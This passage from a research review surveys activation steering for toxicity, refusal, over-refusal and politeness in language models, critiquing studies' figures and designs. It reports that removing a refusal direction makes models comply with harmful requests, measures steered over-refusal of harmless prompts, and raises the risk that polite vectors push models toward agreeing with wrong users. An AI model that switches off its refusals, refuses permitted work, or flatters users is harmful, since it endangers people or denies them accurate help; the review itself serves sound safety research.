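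An overall toxicity rate can't show whether a steering vector reduces every kind of toxicity. If most toxic continuations contain profanity and few contain threats, a vector that removes only the profanity will still lower the rate substantially. A better test would compute a vector from one kind of toxicity and measure its effect on each of the others separately. Until someone does this, anyone concerned mainly with threats would need to test for them directly.

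### Steering only the tokens that need it

Most of these methods steer every token the model writes, but several gated methods switch steering on and off. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) studied one in *Right Token, Right Time*. They fixed the share of tokens that a method may steer and examined which tokens to choose. Every method in their comparison added the same vector at the same strength, so only the choice of tokens differed. They built the vector from the ten sparse-autoencoder features that most distinguish toxic from neutral text.

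Their simpler method, CFP, steers the tokens whose activations project least onto the non-toxic direction. The other, CLABS, also remembers how the text has been going. Its probability of steering a token is

*p = p₀ + 1.0·e + 0.2·E*

where *e* is the current token's shortfall from a target projection, *E* is a running average of the shortfall over roughly the last five tokens, and *p₀* keeps the overall share of steered tokens at the chosen level. A shortfall that stays at 0.3 eventually adds 0.36 to the probability. If it swings between 0.3 and −0.3 from token to token, it adds about 0.31 at its worst moments. The memory therefore makes a fairly modest difference.

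When half the tokens were steered in Gemma 2 2B, choosing them at random lowered the average toxicity score by 0.12. Responding to the current token alone lowered it by 0.21, and adding the memory brought this to 0.24. Perplexity was 8.4 without steering, 9.8 with random choice and 8.6 with CLABS. Most of the gain comes from responding to the current token, which CFP already does.

Eshraghi and colleagues then had the same model answer 200 everyday instructions with the toxicity vector still in place. Two judges compared each answer with the unsteered one, and a score above 50% means that they preferred the steered answer:

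| Method | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 23.0 |
| Prompt | 42.4% | 46.3% | 23.5 |
| Every token steered | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Random half | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| CFP, half | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| CLABS, half | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

Steering every token nearly doubled the perplexity, while steering the right half hardly changed it.

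The prompt in this table is the only prompt baseline in the four comparisons. Eshraghi and colleagues tried many versions, from a one-line request to a list of strict rules, and kept the one that produced the least toxic output while remaining coherent. Both of their methods reduced toxicity more than the prompt did, except when they could steer very few tokens. But they tested two base models, which lack the training that teaches a chat model to follow instructions. In one published example, the prompted model continued a profane complaint about a gaming community with more profanity. A chat model would probably have followed the rules better, so the result favours steering for base models but doesn't show which method is better for a chat assistant.

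### Steering to individual users' preferences

People disagree about how blunt an answer may be, so the least toxic answer isn't always the one a user wants. In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B closer to the level of toxicity that users preferred. The preferences come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from varied backgrounds rate models' answers.

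Diaconescu first computed a single CAA vector for all users from 200 pairs of preferred and less preferred answers, and added it at layers 16 to 22. He judged the steering by the average gap between the Perspective API scores of the model's answer and the preferred answer for toxicity, profanity and identity attack. Steering that makes an answer milder than the preferred one therefore also counts as an error.

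| Strength | Average gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0215 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0148 | 7.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.0164 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.0189 | 41 |
| 2.0 | 0.0199 | 48,581 |

The gap shrank by 31% at a strength of 0.3 and by 24% at 0.6, with little harm to the text. At 2.0 the model got stuck in repetitive loops, but the average gap was still smaller than without steering, so someone who looked only at toxicity would have counted this as a mild improvement. The MMLU score at 0.6 was 67.4%, compared with 66.8% without steering, which is within the margin of error. Diaconescu did not run MMLU at higher strengths and advises staying below 1.0.

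At a strength of 0.3, almost all the improvement came from sensitive or borderline prompts, while answers to harmless factual questions hardly changed. Diaconescu takes this as evidence that the vector captures users' values rather than simply making every answer milder. But a vector that only made answers milder could produce the same pattern, since an answer about comfortable shoes contains no toxicity to remove. One of the failures suggests this second explanation. A user who argued that assisted suicide should be illegal preferred an answer with a toxicity score of 0.163. The unsteered answer scored 0.118, and steering lowered the score to 0.047, further from that of the preferred answer.

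Diaconescu personalised the steering by computing separate vectors for toxicity, identity attack, profanity and threat, and combining them with weights for each user. One set of weights was based on the toxicity of answers the user had disliked, and the other on a statistical model of the user's choices. Both kept perplexity close to or below its unsteered level at moderate strengths, and reduced the gap by 15 to 20% at their better settings. The first set made the preferred answer relatively more probable in 60% of cases and the second in 55%, compared with 54% for the shared vector and 50% by chance. The test had only 197 cases and a standard error of 3.6 points, so it can't establish that personal vectors beat the shared one.

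The statistical support for the study as a whole is thin. Only three of 13 settings gave a significant reduction before correction for multiple tests, with *p*-values of 0.007, 0.035 and 0.035. The best result, from the shared vector at a strength of 0.6, remains significant after correction for the five strengths in its own series, which lowers the limit to 0.05/5, or 0.01. Diaconescu writes that it also remains significant after correction across all the settings, but its *p*-value of 0.007 is above the limit of about 0.004 for the smallest *p*-value in 13 tests.

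## Steering refusal

More refusal is an improvement only when the request is harmful, whereas less toxicity almost always is. A test of refusal steering therefore needs to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal). If a vector raises both rates, it may just have made the model more likely to refuse any request.

### One direction can make a model refuse

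Arditi and colleagues made 13 chat models refuse harmless requests by adding a difference-of-means vector to their activations. Removing the vector made the models refuse harmful requests less often. To find the vector for each model, they computed a candidate at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, and kept the one that worked best on validation examples. To test over-refusal, they added the vector at the layer it came from and gave the models 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, which the models normally answer. The models belonged to five families and had gone through two kinds of safety training, so the result isn't specific to one developer's method.

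In the smallest Qwen model, activations pointed much more strongly along the direction for harmful instructions than for harmless ones, so the direction is active even without steering.

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction only for its effect, and they note that it might represent harm or danger instead. That caution fits Zhao and colleagues' later finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The 13 models also all answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* finds that such reasoning, called chain-of-thought, disrupts simple steering of refusal.

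### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi's direction came only from harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are unclear or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether those refusals use the same direction. They computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 kinds:

| Reason to decline | Kinds of request |
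|---|---|
| Safety or policy | General safety (from two datasets), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice the model isn't qualified to give |
| Beyond the model's abilities | Unsupported tasks such as transcribing audio, questions that treat the model as a person |
| Unclear request | Incomplete requests, requests with no determinate answer |
| No good reason | Harmless requests that sound harmful |

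Joad and colleagues derived each direction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. For the last row, they replaced the prompts a model should decline with harmless ones that it might wrongly refuse. These sets are small, but repeated samples of the same kind gave nearly the same direction in Gemma, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99.

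Directions for different kinds of refusal were much less alike. Joad and colleagues put the typical cosine similarity at 0.4 to 0.6, but the full table for Gemma shows a wider spread. Of its 55 pairs, 18 fall in that range, 11 are lower and 26 are higher. The directions for hate speech and crime are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and harmless-but-alarming ones are nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. The safety refusals form one cluster and the refusals of unclear or unsupported requests another. Even a similarity of 0.5 is strong, though, because random directions have a cosine similarity close to 0.

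To compare what the directions do, Joad and colleagues steered each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group, which leaves both rates room to move. Some of the results for Gemma follow, with the refusal rate for harmful prompts first in each cell and the over-refusal rate second:

| Direction added | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
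|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |
| Hate speech | 94% / 22% | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

At a strength of 100, every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything. Llama and Qwen mostly did the same at the strengths chosen for them. The incomplete-request direction was the weakest in both, with refusal rates of 65% and 70% in Llama and about 50% for each in Qwen.

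Joad and colleagues conclude that all these directions act as the same control knob, with nearly identical trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal, but "nearly identical" seems too strong for the middle of the range. When 98% of harmful prompts were refused, over-refusal was 65% for the hate-speech direction, 82% for professional advice and 88% for incomplete requests. This comparison is rough, because one or two prompts can decide which cells count as 98%. The trade-offs are most alike at the top of the range, where both rates have reached their limit and can hardly differ between directions.

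The low over-refusal at a strength of 10 is also hard to interpret, because it is well below the 50% at which Gemma supposedly started. When Joad and colleagues reran Llama without steering, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the harmless ones, not half of each. Gemma probably didn't start at 50% either.

In Llama, weak steering with the crime direction, at a strength of 1, raised refusal of harmful prompts from 44% without steering to 60%, and over-refusal only from 26% to 31%. This is a far better trade-off than at high strengths, but the accuracies the paper lists beside these rates don't follow from them, so the figures need checking.

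The choice of direction had a clearer effect on how the models refused. Joad and colleagues had a judge model sort 25 steered answers per direction by the reason they gave. With the general-safety direction, all of Gemma's refusals cited safety or ethics. With the direction for treating the model as a person, all cited its limits as an AI. With the incomplete-request direction, 76% treated the request as unclear. One sample reply for that direction began, "I can't understand what you're saying".

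This control over style was weaker in the other models. When Joad and colleagues steered Llama and Qwen along the treating-as-a-person direction, safety was still the most common reason given for refusing, at 48% and 64%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with two directions. Adding either one generally made models refuse more, citing a lack of knowledge with the knowledge direction and danger with the safety direction.

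Joad and colleagues explain the shared effect with features from sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that fired more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Nearly 900 features were on all 11 lists. Lists this long may include many features that hardly fire, which would inflate the overlap. In a more direct test, they used only the top ten features for each kind. Adding the average direction of these features again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

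### How many dimensions refusal needs

If many directions can cause refusal, a method may need to control several at once. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built AutoLexSteer, define how many in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They replace the single vector with a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of *k* vectors. They call a behaviour *t*-dimensional if control improves as *k* rises to *t* and then levels off. Adding the vectors must cause the behaviour, and removing the subspace must suppress it. An answer counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

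They compared two types of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 contrasting pairs for each:

- For safety refusal, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues did.
- For refusal in general contexts, they contrasted a refusal with a helpful answer to the same harmless question, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion. Another model wrote both responses under instruction.

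Safety refusal turned out to be one-dimensional, since a single direction gave nearly all the available control and using up to five added little. In Llama, adding more vectors caused refusal in general contexts more reliably, up to three vectors, but removing even a five-dimensional subspace barely reduced it. In Qwen, removing the subspace changed how often the model refused in these contexts, but it also made many answers incoherent.

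Part of the difference between the two types of refusal may come from the set-up. In the test of general refusal, the prompt included an instruction to refuse every request. Steering had to overcome that instruction throughout, so the test may have measured instruction-following as much as refusal. Wang and colleagues also read the general-refusal activations at the last token of a written response, the position that gave the weakest steering in Hundia and colleagues' comparison. For safety refusal, they read the activations at the end of the request. It would be worth repeating the experiment with activations averaged over the response before concluding that five dimensions are too few.

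### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) had already challenged the idea of a single refusal direction in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradient descent, rather than averaged activations, to search for vectors that control refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search from single vectors to regions of activation space.

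The regions they looked for are cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors in which no weight is negative:

*r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0*

Suppose that adding either *b₁* = (1, 0) or *b₂* = (0, 1) makes a model refuse. The cone they span contains (0.6, 0.8), which pushes toward refusal along both directions, but not (0.6, −0.8), whose two components would have opposite effects on refusal. A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone if all of them control refusal.

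They found such cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They checked each cone by testing 256 directions drawn from it at random. As the number of dimensions rose, more of these directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models. Because the cones deteriorate gradually, five is not an exact count of anything in the network.

The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal, but their effects can still depend on one another. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference of means and removed one of the two from the activations. The other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

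Several refusal directions passed this test, though each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. Their effects also added up when Wollschläger and colleagues intervened on several at once, as one would expect if the directions belong to different mechanisms. A vector found by gradient descent might lie in a part of the space that the model never uses, so they also confirmed that changing a prompt can alter how strongly one of these directions appears. Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target responses, produced with the ordinary difference of means, to search for every direction, and they acknowledge that this may keep the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

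### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what "a single direction" means. Arditi's claim has held up well if it means that one direction is enough to control safety refusal, and Wang and colleagues confirm it in that sense. It is wrong as a claim that only one such direction exists, because the cones contain infinitely many, and Wang and colleagues also got comparable control from the distinct directions that different methods produced.

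Joad and Wang report different results on refusals unrelated to safety, but neither study shows that the other is wrong. In Joad's tests, a direction derived from unclear or unsupported requests was usually enough to cause refusal. In Wang's, five dimensions weren't enough to control refusal, but the failures came mainly from trying to suppress it. Joad's results on suppression point the same way, since removing the safety direction left many of the other refusals in place. The two studies also tested different kinds of refusal. Joad's models declined because they lacked information or an ability, while Wang's declined because they had been instructed to.

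The papers disagree about the mechanisms underlying the directions. Wollschläger and colleagues infer several independent mechanisms, while Joad and colleagues infer a shared core with variations in style. Resolving this disagreement requires evidence from inside the network, because separate mechanisms could all produce the same "I'm sorry" in the output.

### How the vector reaches the output

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a graph in which each connection runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to the input of a later one. Gemma has 8,790 connections after the layer where the vector enters, and Qwen has 195,865.

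To find out which of these matter, they compare a steered run with an unsteered one on the same text. If only one connection takes its value from the steered run, its effect is how far the prediction moves toward the token that the steered model would write. Measuring this separately for every connection would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients and average them over all the response tokens where the two runs disagree. They then build a circuit from the connections that matter most.

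The score for a circuit, called faithfulness, is

*faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]*

where *m* is the model's preference for the steered token over the unsteered one, and the term in brackets says which connections carry steered values. If *m* is −2 with no steered connections, 8 with all of them and 6.5 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85%. Reaching 85% took about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The connections outside the circuit had almost no effect on their own. Refusal steering therefore works through a fairly small part of the network, although 10% of Gemma's connections is still about 900.

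The next experiment looked at attention. An attention head computes scores, which determine how much it reads from each earlier token, and values, which determine what it reads there. Steering could make a model refuse by drawing its attention to different words or by changing what it picks up from the same words. Cheng and colleagues tested this by running each step without steering, recording the scores, and then running it with steering but with the recorded scores in place. They also froze the values in the same way and blocked some of the vector's direct effects:

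| What the steering could not change | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Attention scores | 8.83% |
| Attention values | 64.00% |
| Attention values, direct effect of the vector only | 47.00% |
| MLPs, direct effect of the vector only | 45.17% |

The averages cover three models and steering both toward and away from refusal. The losses overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. The steered Llama model answered only 3% of harmless requests. It answered 14% with the attention scores frozen and 99% with the values frozen, so freezing the values removed almost all of the steering's effect. The vector apparently has little effect on which words the model attends to, but changes the information it takes from them.

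Part of this change can be calculated without a prompt, since a head transforms the vector with the same weights whatever the text is about. Cheng and colleagues passed the steering vector through individual heads and looked up which vocabulary words the results most resembled. One head in Gemma gave words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition". The method gave readable words even for a vector that itself resembled only meaningless strings. Another head worked against the steering, offsetting some of the push toward refusal, and its output became readable only when they reversed its sign.

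Cheng and colleagues then compared the difference of means with two vectors trained by gradient descent, one to make example responses more probable and the other to make the model prefer one response to its opposite. In Gemma and Llama, the three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

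Very different vectors can have the same effect if later layers respond to only a small part of each. For example, (1, 0, 3) and (1, 3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but they steer identically if the later layers respond only to the first number. Refusal vectors seem to be somewhat like this. Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96% of a vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the steering effect. The numbers that mattered most also overlapped between the three vectors more than chance would explain.

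These findings support Joad's shared core over separate mechanisms, but only for the three vectors that Cheng and colleagues tested. All three concerned refusal of harmful requests and were applied at the same layer. They did not test Wollschläger's independent directions, which might use a different circuit. Running the same analysis on Joad's 11 directions would show whether refusals of unclear requests use the same circuit as refusals of dangerous ones.

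### Reducing over-refusal

A shared pathway would help to explain why over-refusal is so hard to avoid. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured its cost in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They held one refusal-related feature at a constant high value, whatever the prompt, and compared this with a system prompt about safety. These are the refusal rates on WildGuard, a test that includes harmful requests in disguise:

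| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% |

At the lower setting, 10, the model refused 32 more unsafe prompts per hundred and 35 more safe ones. The system prompt had a smaller effect in almost the same ratio, with 11 more unsafe prompts refused and 12 more safe ones. Raising the setting from 10 to 12 gave a much worse tradeoff, as the model refused five more unsafe prompts and 28 more safe ones.

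Steering helped even less on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Phi-3 already refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts, and the lower setting raised this only to 92.0%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 21.6% to 36.4%. MMLU accuracy also fell from 68.8% to 58.6%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

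*OPIUM* (2026) tries to limit the cost by optimising the intervention for two objectives at once. Its tests use 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 318 harmless ones from FalseReject, a test of over-refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, it compares with an ordinary refusal vector as follows:

| Method | Harmful requests answered (lower is better) | Harmless requests answered in full (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
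| No steering | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |

OPIUM improves on the unsteered model in both harmful compliance and full answers to harmless requests, while the ordinary vector improves only harmful compliance. But OPIUM reduces harmful compliance by only 5 percentage points, compared with 18 for the ordinary vector. Its net gains are small, about 16 requests in each test. It helped less in Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised full answers to harmless requests from 39.0% with the ordinary vector to 41.0% and kept harmful compliance below the unsteered level. Someone mainly concerned about misuse might still prefer the ordinary vector.

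Mistaken refusals may have their own direction. Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that a model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which comes from refused harmful prompts. The similarity rose to 0.39 when they took the usual direction from XSTest.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that the two kinds of refusal differ. Refusals of harmful requests followed one direction whatever the task, while mistaken refusals lay among the requests the model answered for the same task. One direction may therefore be too crude for all mistaken refusals, and each task may need its own.

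*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) uses this separation. It computes a false-refusal vector from harmless requests that sound harmful and a true-refusal vector from harmful ones. It then subtracts the part of the false-refusal vector that lies along the true-refusal vector, and removes what remains from the activations. This should protect refusal of harmful requests, but Wollschläger's experiment showed that vectors at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so the refusal rate for harmful requests has to be measured again after any such correction. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in models that take audio input, steering somewhat reduced mistaken refusals but could also reduce justified ones.

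A better refusal vector can also improve the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. On XSTest, Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient-based vector refused more harmful requests than the difference of means at any given level of over-refusal. AutoLexSteer also beat CAA on both measures. Both methods still apply the same push to every request, a problem that *AlphaSteer* (2025) and similar methods address by making the steering depend on the input.

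## Steering politeness and tone

Researchers have tested far fewer steering vectors for politeness than for toxicity or refusal. One difficulty is that a reply can be polite by being friendly or by keeping a respectful distance, which sound different. Another is that a vector meant to make a model more polite may also make it less critical.

### What politeness consists of

The standard theory of politeness, by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, starts from "face", the social self-image that people want to maintain. Positive politeness supports the listener's face through friendliness, compliments and interest, as in "Lovely draft! Send me the next one?" Negative politeness avoids imposing on the listener through indirectness, hedging and deference, as in "Sorry to trouble you, but might you have time to send the next draft?"

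In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and language models give feedback on performances such as a piano recital. The models relied more on hedging and indirectness, even where people preferred to be friendly. If a model writes the polite half of a contrast set, the resulting vector may therefore steer toward hedging more than toward friendliness.

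Politeness and toxicity are both matters of judgement. Most toxicity researchers share a definition and a threshold, but the politeness studies discussed here each use a different judge. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts and a model both counted "please" and "thank you" as polite, but the model put too much weight on phrases such as "I think" and "could you", which don't always signal politeness.

People can agree well about politeness when the examples are clear. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, sorted 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish into five kinds of polite, impolite and plain speech. Their annotators reached an average agreement of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. But each prompt was written with a particular kind of politeness in mind, which makes the task easier than labelling everyday text.

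Markers of politeness also differ between languages. Hindi has three common words for "you" that show different degrees of respect, while English has one, so an English contrast set contains no examples of that choice. Mehta and colleagues found that models gave their best answers to courteous or direct prompts in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

### Direct tests

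Two studies report how often steering changed a text from polite to impolite or the reverse. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, amplified the sparse-autoencoder features that fire more often on sentences in the target tone, while GPT-2 Small continued a sentence written in the opposite tone. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, asked Llama 3 8B to rewrite sentences in the opposite style. They switched off neurons specific to the original style and adjusted the word probabilities to keep the text fluent. Neither study used a difference of means.

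| Model and task | Change of tone | Reached target without steering | Reached target with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, continuing | Polite to impolite | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, continuing | Impolite to polite | 5.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, rewriting | Polite to impolite | 14.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, rewriting | Impolite to polite | 79.5% | 80.6% |

Llama could already make text more polite when asked, so steering added almost nothing on that task. Without steering, it returned 34% of the polite sentences unchanged when asked to make them impolite. Lai and colleagues suggest that its training data contain too little impolite text.

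GPT-2 became less fluent at the steering strength that produced these results, with a perplexity of 34.8. At a third of that strength, perplexity was 15.4, but only 23.4% of continuations became impolite and 10.3% polite. Fine-tuning the whole model, at a similar perplexity of 15.9, made fewer continuations impolite (8.1%) but more of them polite (19.4%).

Text can score high on politeness without any change to the model's activations. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) counted which words are more typical of polite, neutral and impolite text. As a model wrote, they raised the probability of words typical of the target tone, choosing only among words that were already likely. GPT-4o recognised the intended tone in 77.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs, compared with 56.7% when they prompted for the tone instead. The study used base models, which follow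 prompts poorly, but the result shows how much vocabulary alone can affect the measured tone. A steering vector that merely makes "thanks" and "please" more likely could also score well.

Researchers have mostly used the difference of means to make models ruder. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, computed an "impolite" vector and three others at different points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. They prompted the model to write in and out of character, and kept only coherent answers that showed the intended trait.

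Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the timing varied between traits. Vectors from the base model still steered the finished chat model. Impoliteness was the only one of the four traits whose steering effect fell after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because those examples are polite.

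Studies define "impolite" differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use it to mean a rude or hostile tone, while *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combines bluntness, irritation and social disregard in one trait. "The last train has gone" is blunt without being irritated or hostile, so vectors with the same name may steer toward different things.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* includes a test of opposed traits, such as hostile versus patient and arrogant versus diplomatic. The researchers derived a vector for each trait by contrasting instructions to show it with instructions to avoid it. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with each vector, and GPT-4o rated the answers for hostility, emotional attunement and coherence.

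Within each pair, the two vectors had roughly opposite effects. Vectors for antisocial traits raised hostility, those for prosocial traits raised attunement, and the text stayed coherent over the range where this happened. This is good evidence that the vectors control tone rather than just disturbing the model. The symmetry is a little less impressive because an instruction to avoid hostility may itself suggest patience. The paper also concludes that the vectors encode dispositions rather than surface style, but ratings of hostility and attunement can't distinguish the two.

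### Formality, emotion and personal style

There is more evidence on other kinds of tone. It helps with method, but it can't tell us how well politeness steering works.

Formality is the trait closest to politeness. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, trained small add-ons to make a model write formally or informally. They then compared the model's activations on the same text with and without an add-on, so that the topic would cancel out. On a scale from 1 to 10, text steered with the resulting vector scored 8.61 for formality and 8.66 for fluency, while text steered with a difference-of-means vector scored 6.83 and 6.25. Both vectors made text informal about equally well.

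Causal-Steer did not fully separate formality from content. When it steered formality and conceptual difficulty together, increasing one also tended to increase the other. A user who wants a more formal answer may therefore get one that is harder to understand.

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) steered sentiment, emotion and Shakespearean style in Alpaca-7B. Steering sentiment and emotion changed answers to subjective questions but had almost no effect on answers to factual ones such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" A test of tone therefore needs prompts whose answers can vary in tone. Their positive-sentiment vector, derived from restaurant reviews, also added repeated mentions of delicious meals to a description of family life in 1980. A politeness vector derived from customer-service emails could similarly add mentions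 of refunds and delivery dates.

Most of these results depend on automatic judges, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Readers noticed the intended emotions, and moderate steering strengths worked best. Steering had a large effect for disgust and a very small one for surprise. Human and automatic ratings of text quality correlated at 0.78 on average, but individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so an automatic judge that works for one tone may fail for another.

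A steering vector can also come from a person's own writing. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write a neutral response to each prompt that a user had answered. They then subtracted the mean activation for the neutral responses from the mean for the user's own. Adding the resulting vector to Llama 2 7B's activations raised its ROUGE-L score, which measures the word sequences its text shares with the user's. The score rose from 0.251 to 0.283 for paraphrased tweets and from 0.109 to 0.137 for titles of scholarly papers, but hardly changed for abstracts.

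Since GPT-3.5 wrote every neutral response, each vector also includes the general differences between human writing and GPT-3.5's. Steering with another user's vector would show how much of the gain is specific to the user.

### Does a polite vector change only manner?

Changing a sentence's tone can easily change its meaning. Lai and colleagues' model turned "It's hot, open the window" into "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is more polite but has the speaker open the window instead of the listener. They measure preserved meaning by the similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences, which isn't reliable enough to detect such changes. "Sorry about that" and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused" get a similarity of only 0.447, though both are apologies.

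Politeness can also make criticism less clear. In Zhao and Hawkins' experiment, people who wanted to be informative about a poor performance often said it "was bad". Models sometimes used softer wording even when the only goal was to inform. This happened without steering, so a polite vector might push them further from plain criticism.

*Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Wu and Henriksson computed a steering vector from the difference of means between impolite and polite answers, along with vectors for six other traits. They then steered three models while the models wrote and graded short school answers. In Qwen3-4B, steering toward politeness lowered the quality of the answers, as did steering toward the opposite of each of the other traits. In Qwen3-32B, steering had no significant effect for any trait. All the experiments used a steering strength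 of 2, which may have been too strong for the smaller model.

Steering graders toward impoliteness made them harsher. In Qwen3-4B, the impolite vector lowered the average grade from 0.760 to 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the largest drop from any of the 14 steering directions, but it amounts to less than a tenth of a point on a three-point question. The instructions used to create the vector also told the model to be "direct and blunt", which could make it harsher as well as ruder. Only steering toward goodness and optimism made graders clearly more lenient, so the study doesn't establish that politeness makes a model less critical.

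*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) found that changing a single number in Qwen3.5-4B's activations made its replies warmer or more distant, but sometimes also made the model less engaged with the task.

None of these studies tested whether a polite vector makes a model agree more with a user who is wrong. Agreement could easily confound the vector, as text length can. If all the polite examples agree with the user and all the rude ones disagree, the vector will push toward agreement as well as politeness. Using examples that agree with the user half the time in each tone would prevent this.

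### An experiment to separate politeness from agreement

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same content in four tones, under both a positive and a negative framing. To get a direction for each tone, it subtracts the average activation over all four tones from that tone's activation, then averages the differences over many pieces of content. A judge compares outputs without knowing which one was steered, and the paper also checks whether positive content stays positive and negative content stays negative.

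The same design would work for politeness, with agreement in place of sentiment. If a user believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the disagreeing replies could be:

| Tone | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Here is the short answer: the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, because it's too narrow." |
| Friendly | "Fun one to think about! The Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, because it's too narrow." |
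| Deferential | "If I may, with respect: the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, because it's too narrow." |
| Rude | "Try reading a book sometime. The Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, because it's too narrow." |

All four replies have 17 words and give the same verdict and reason with the same confidence. The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred claims, half of them true. For each one, write an agreeing and a disagreeing reply in all four tones. Agreement then has no connection with either tone or truth.
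2. Average the activations over each reply and compute separate vectors for friendliness, deference and rudeness by the method above. Compute an agreement vector from the same replies, and check its cosine similarity with each of the others.
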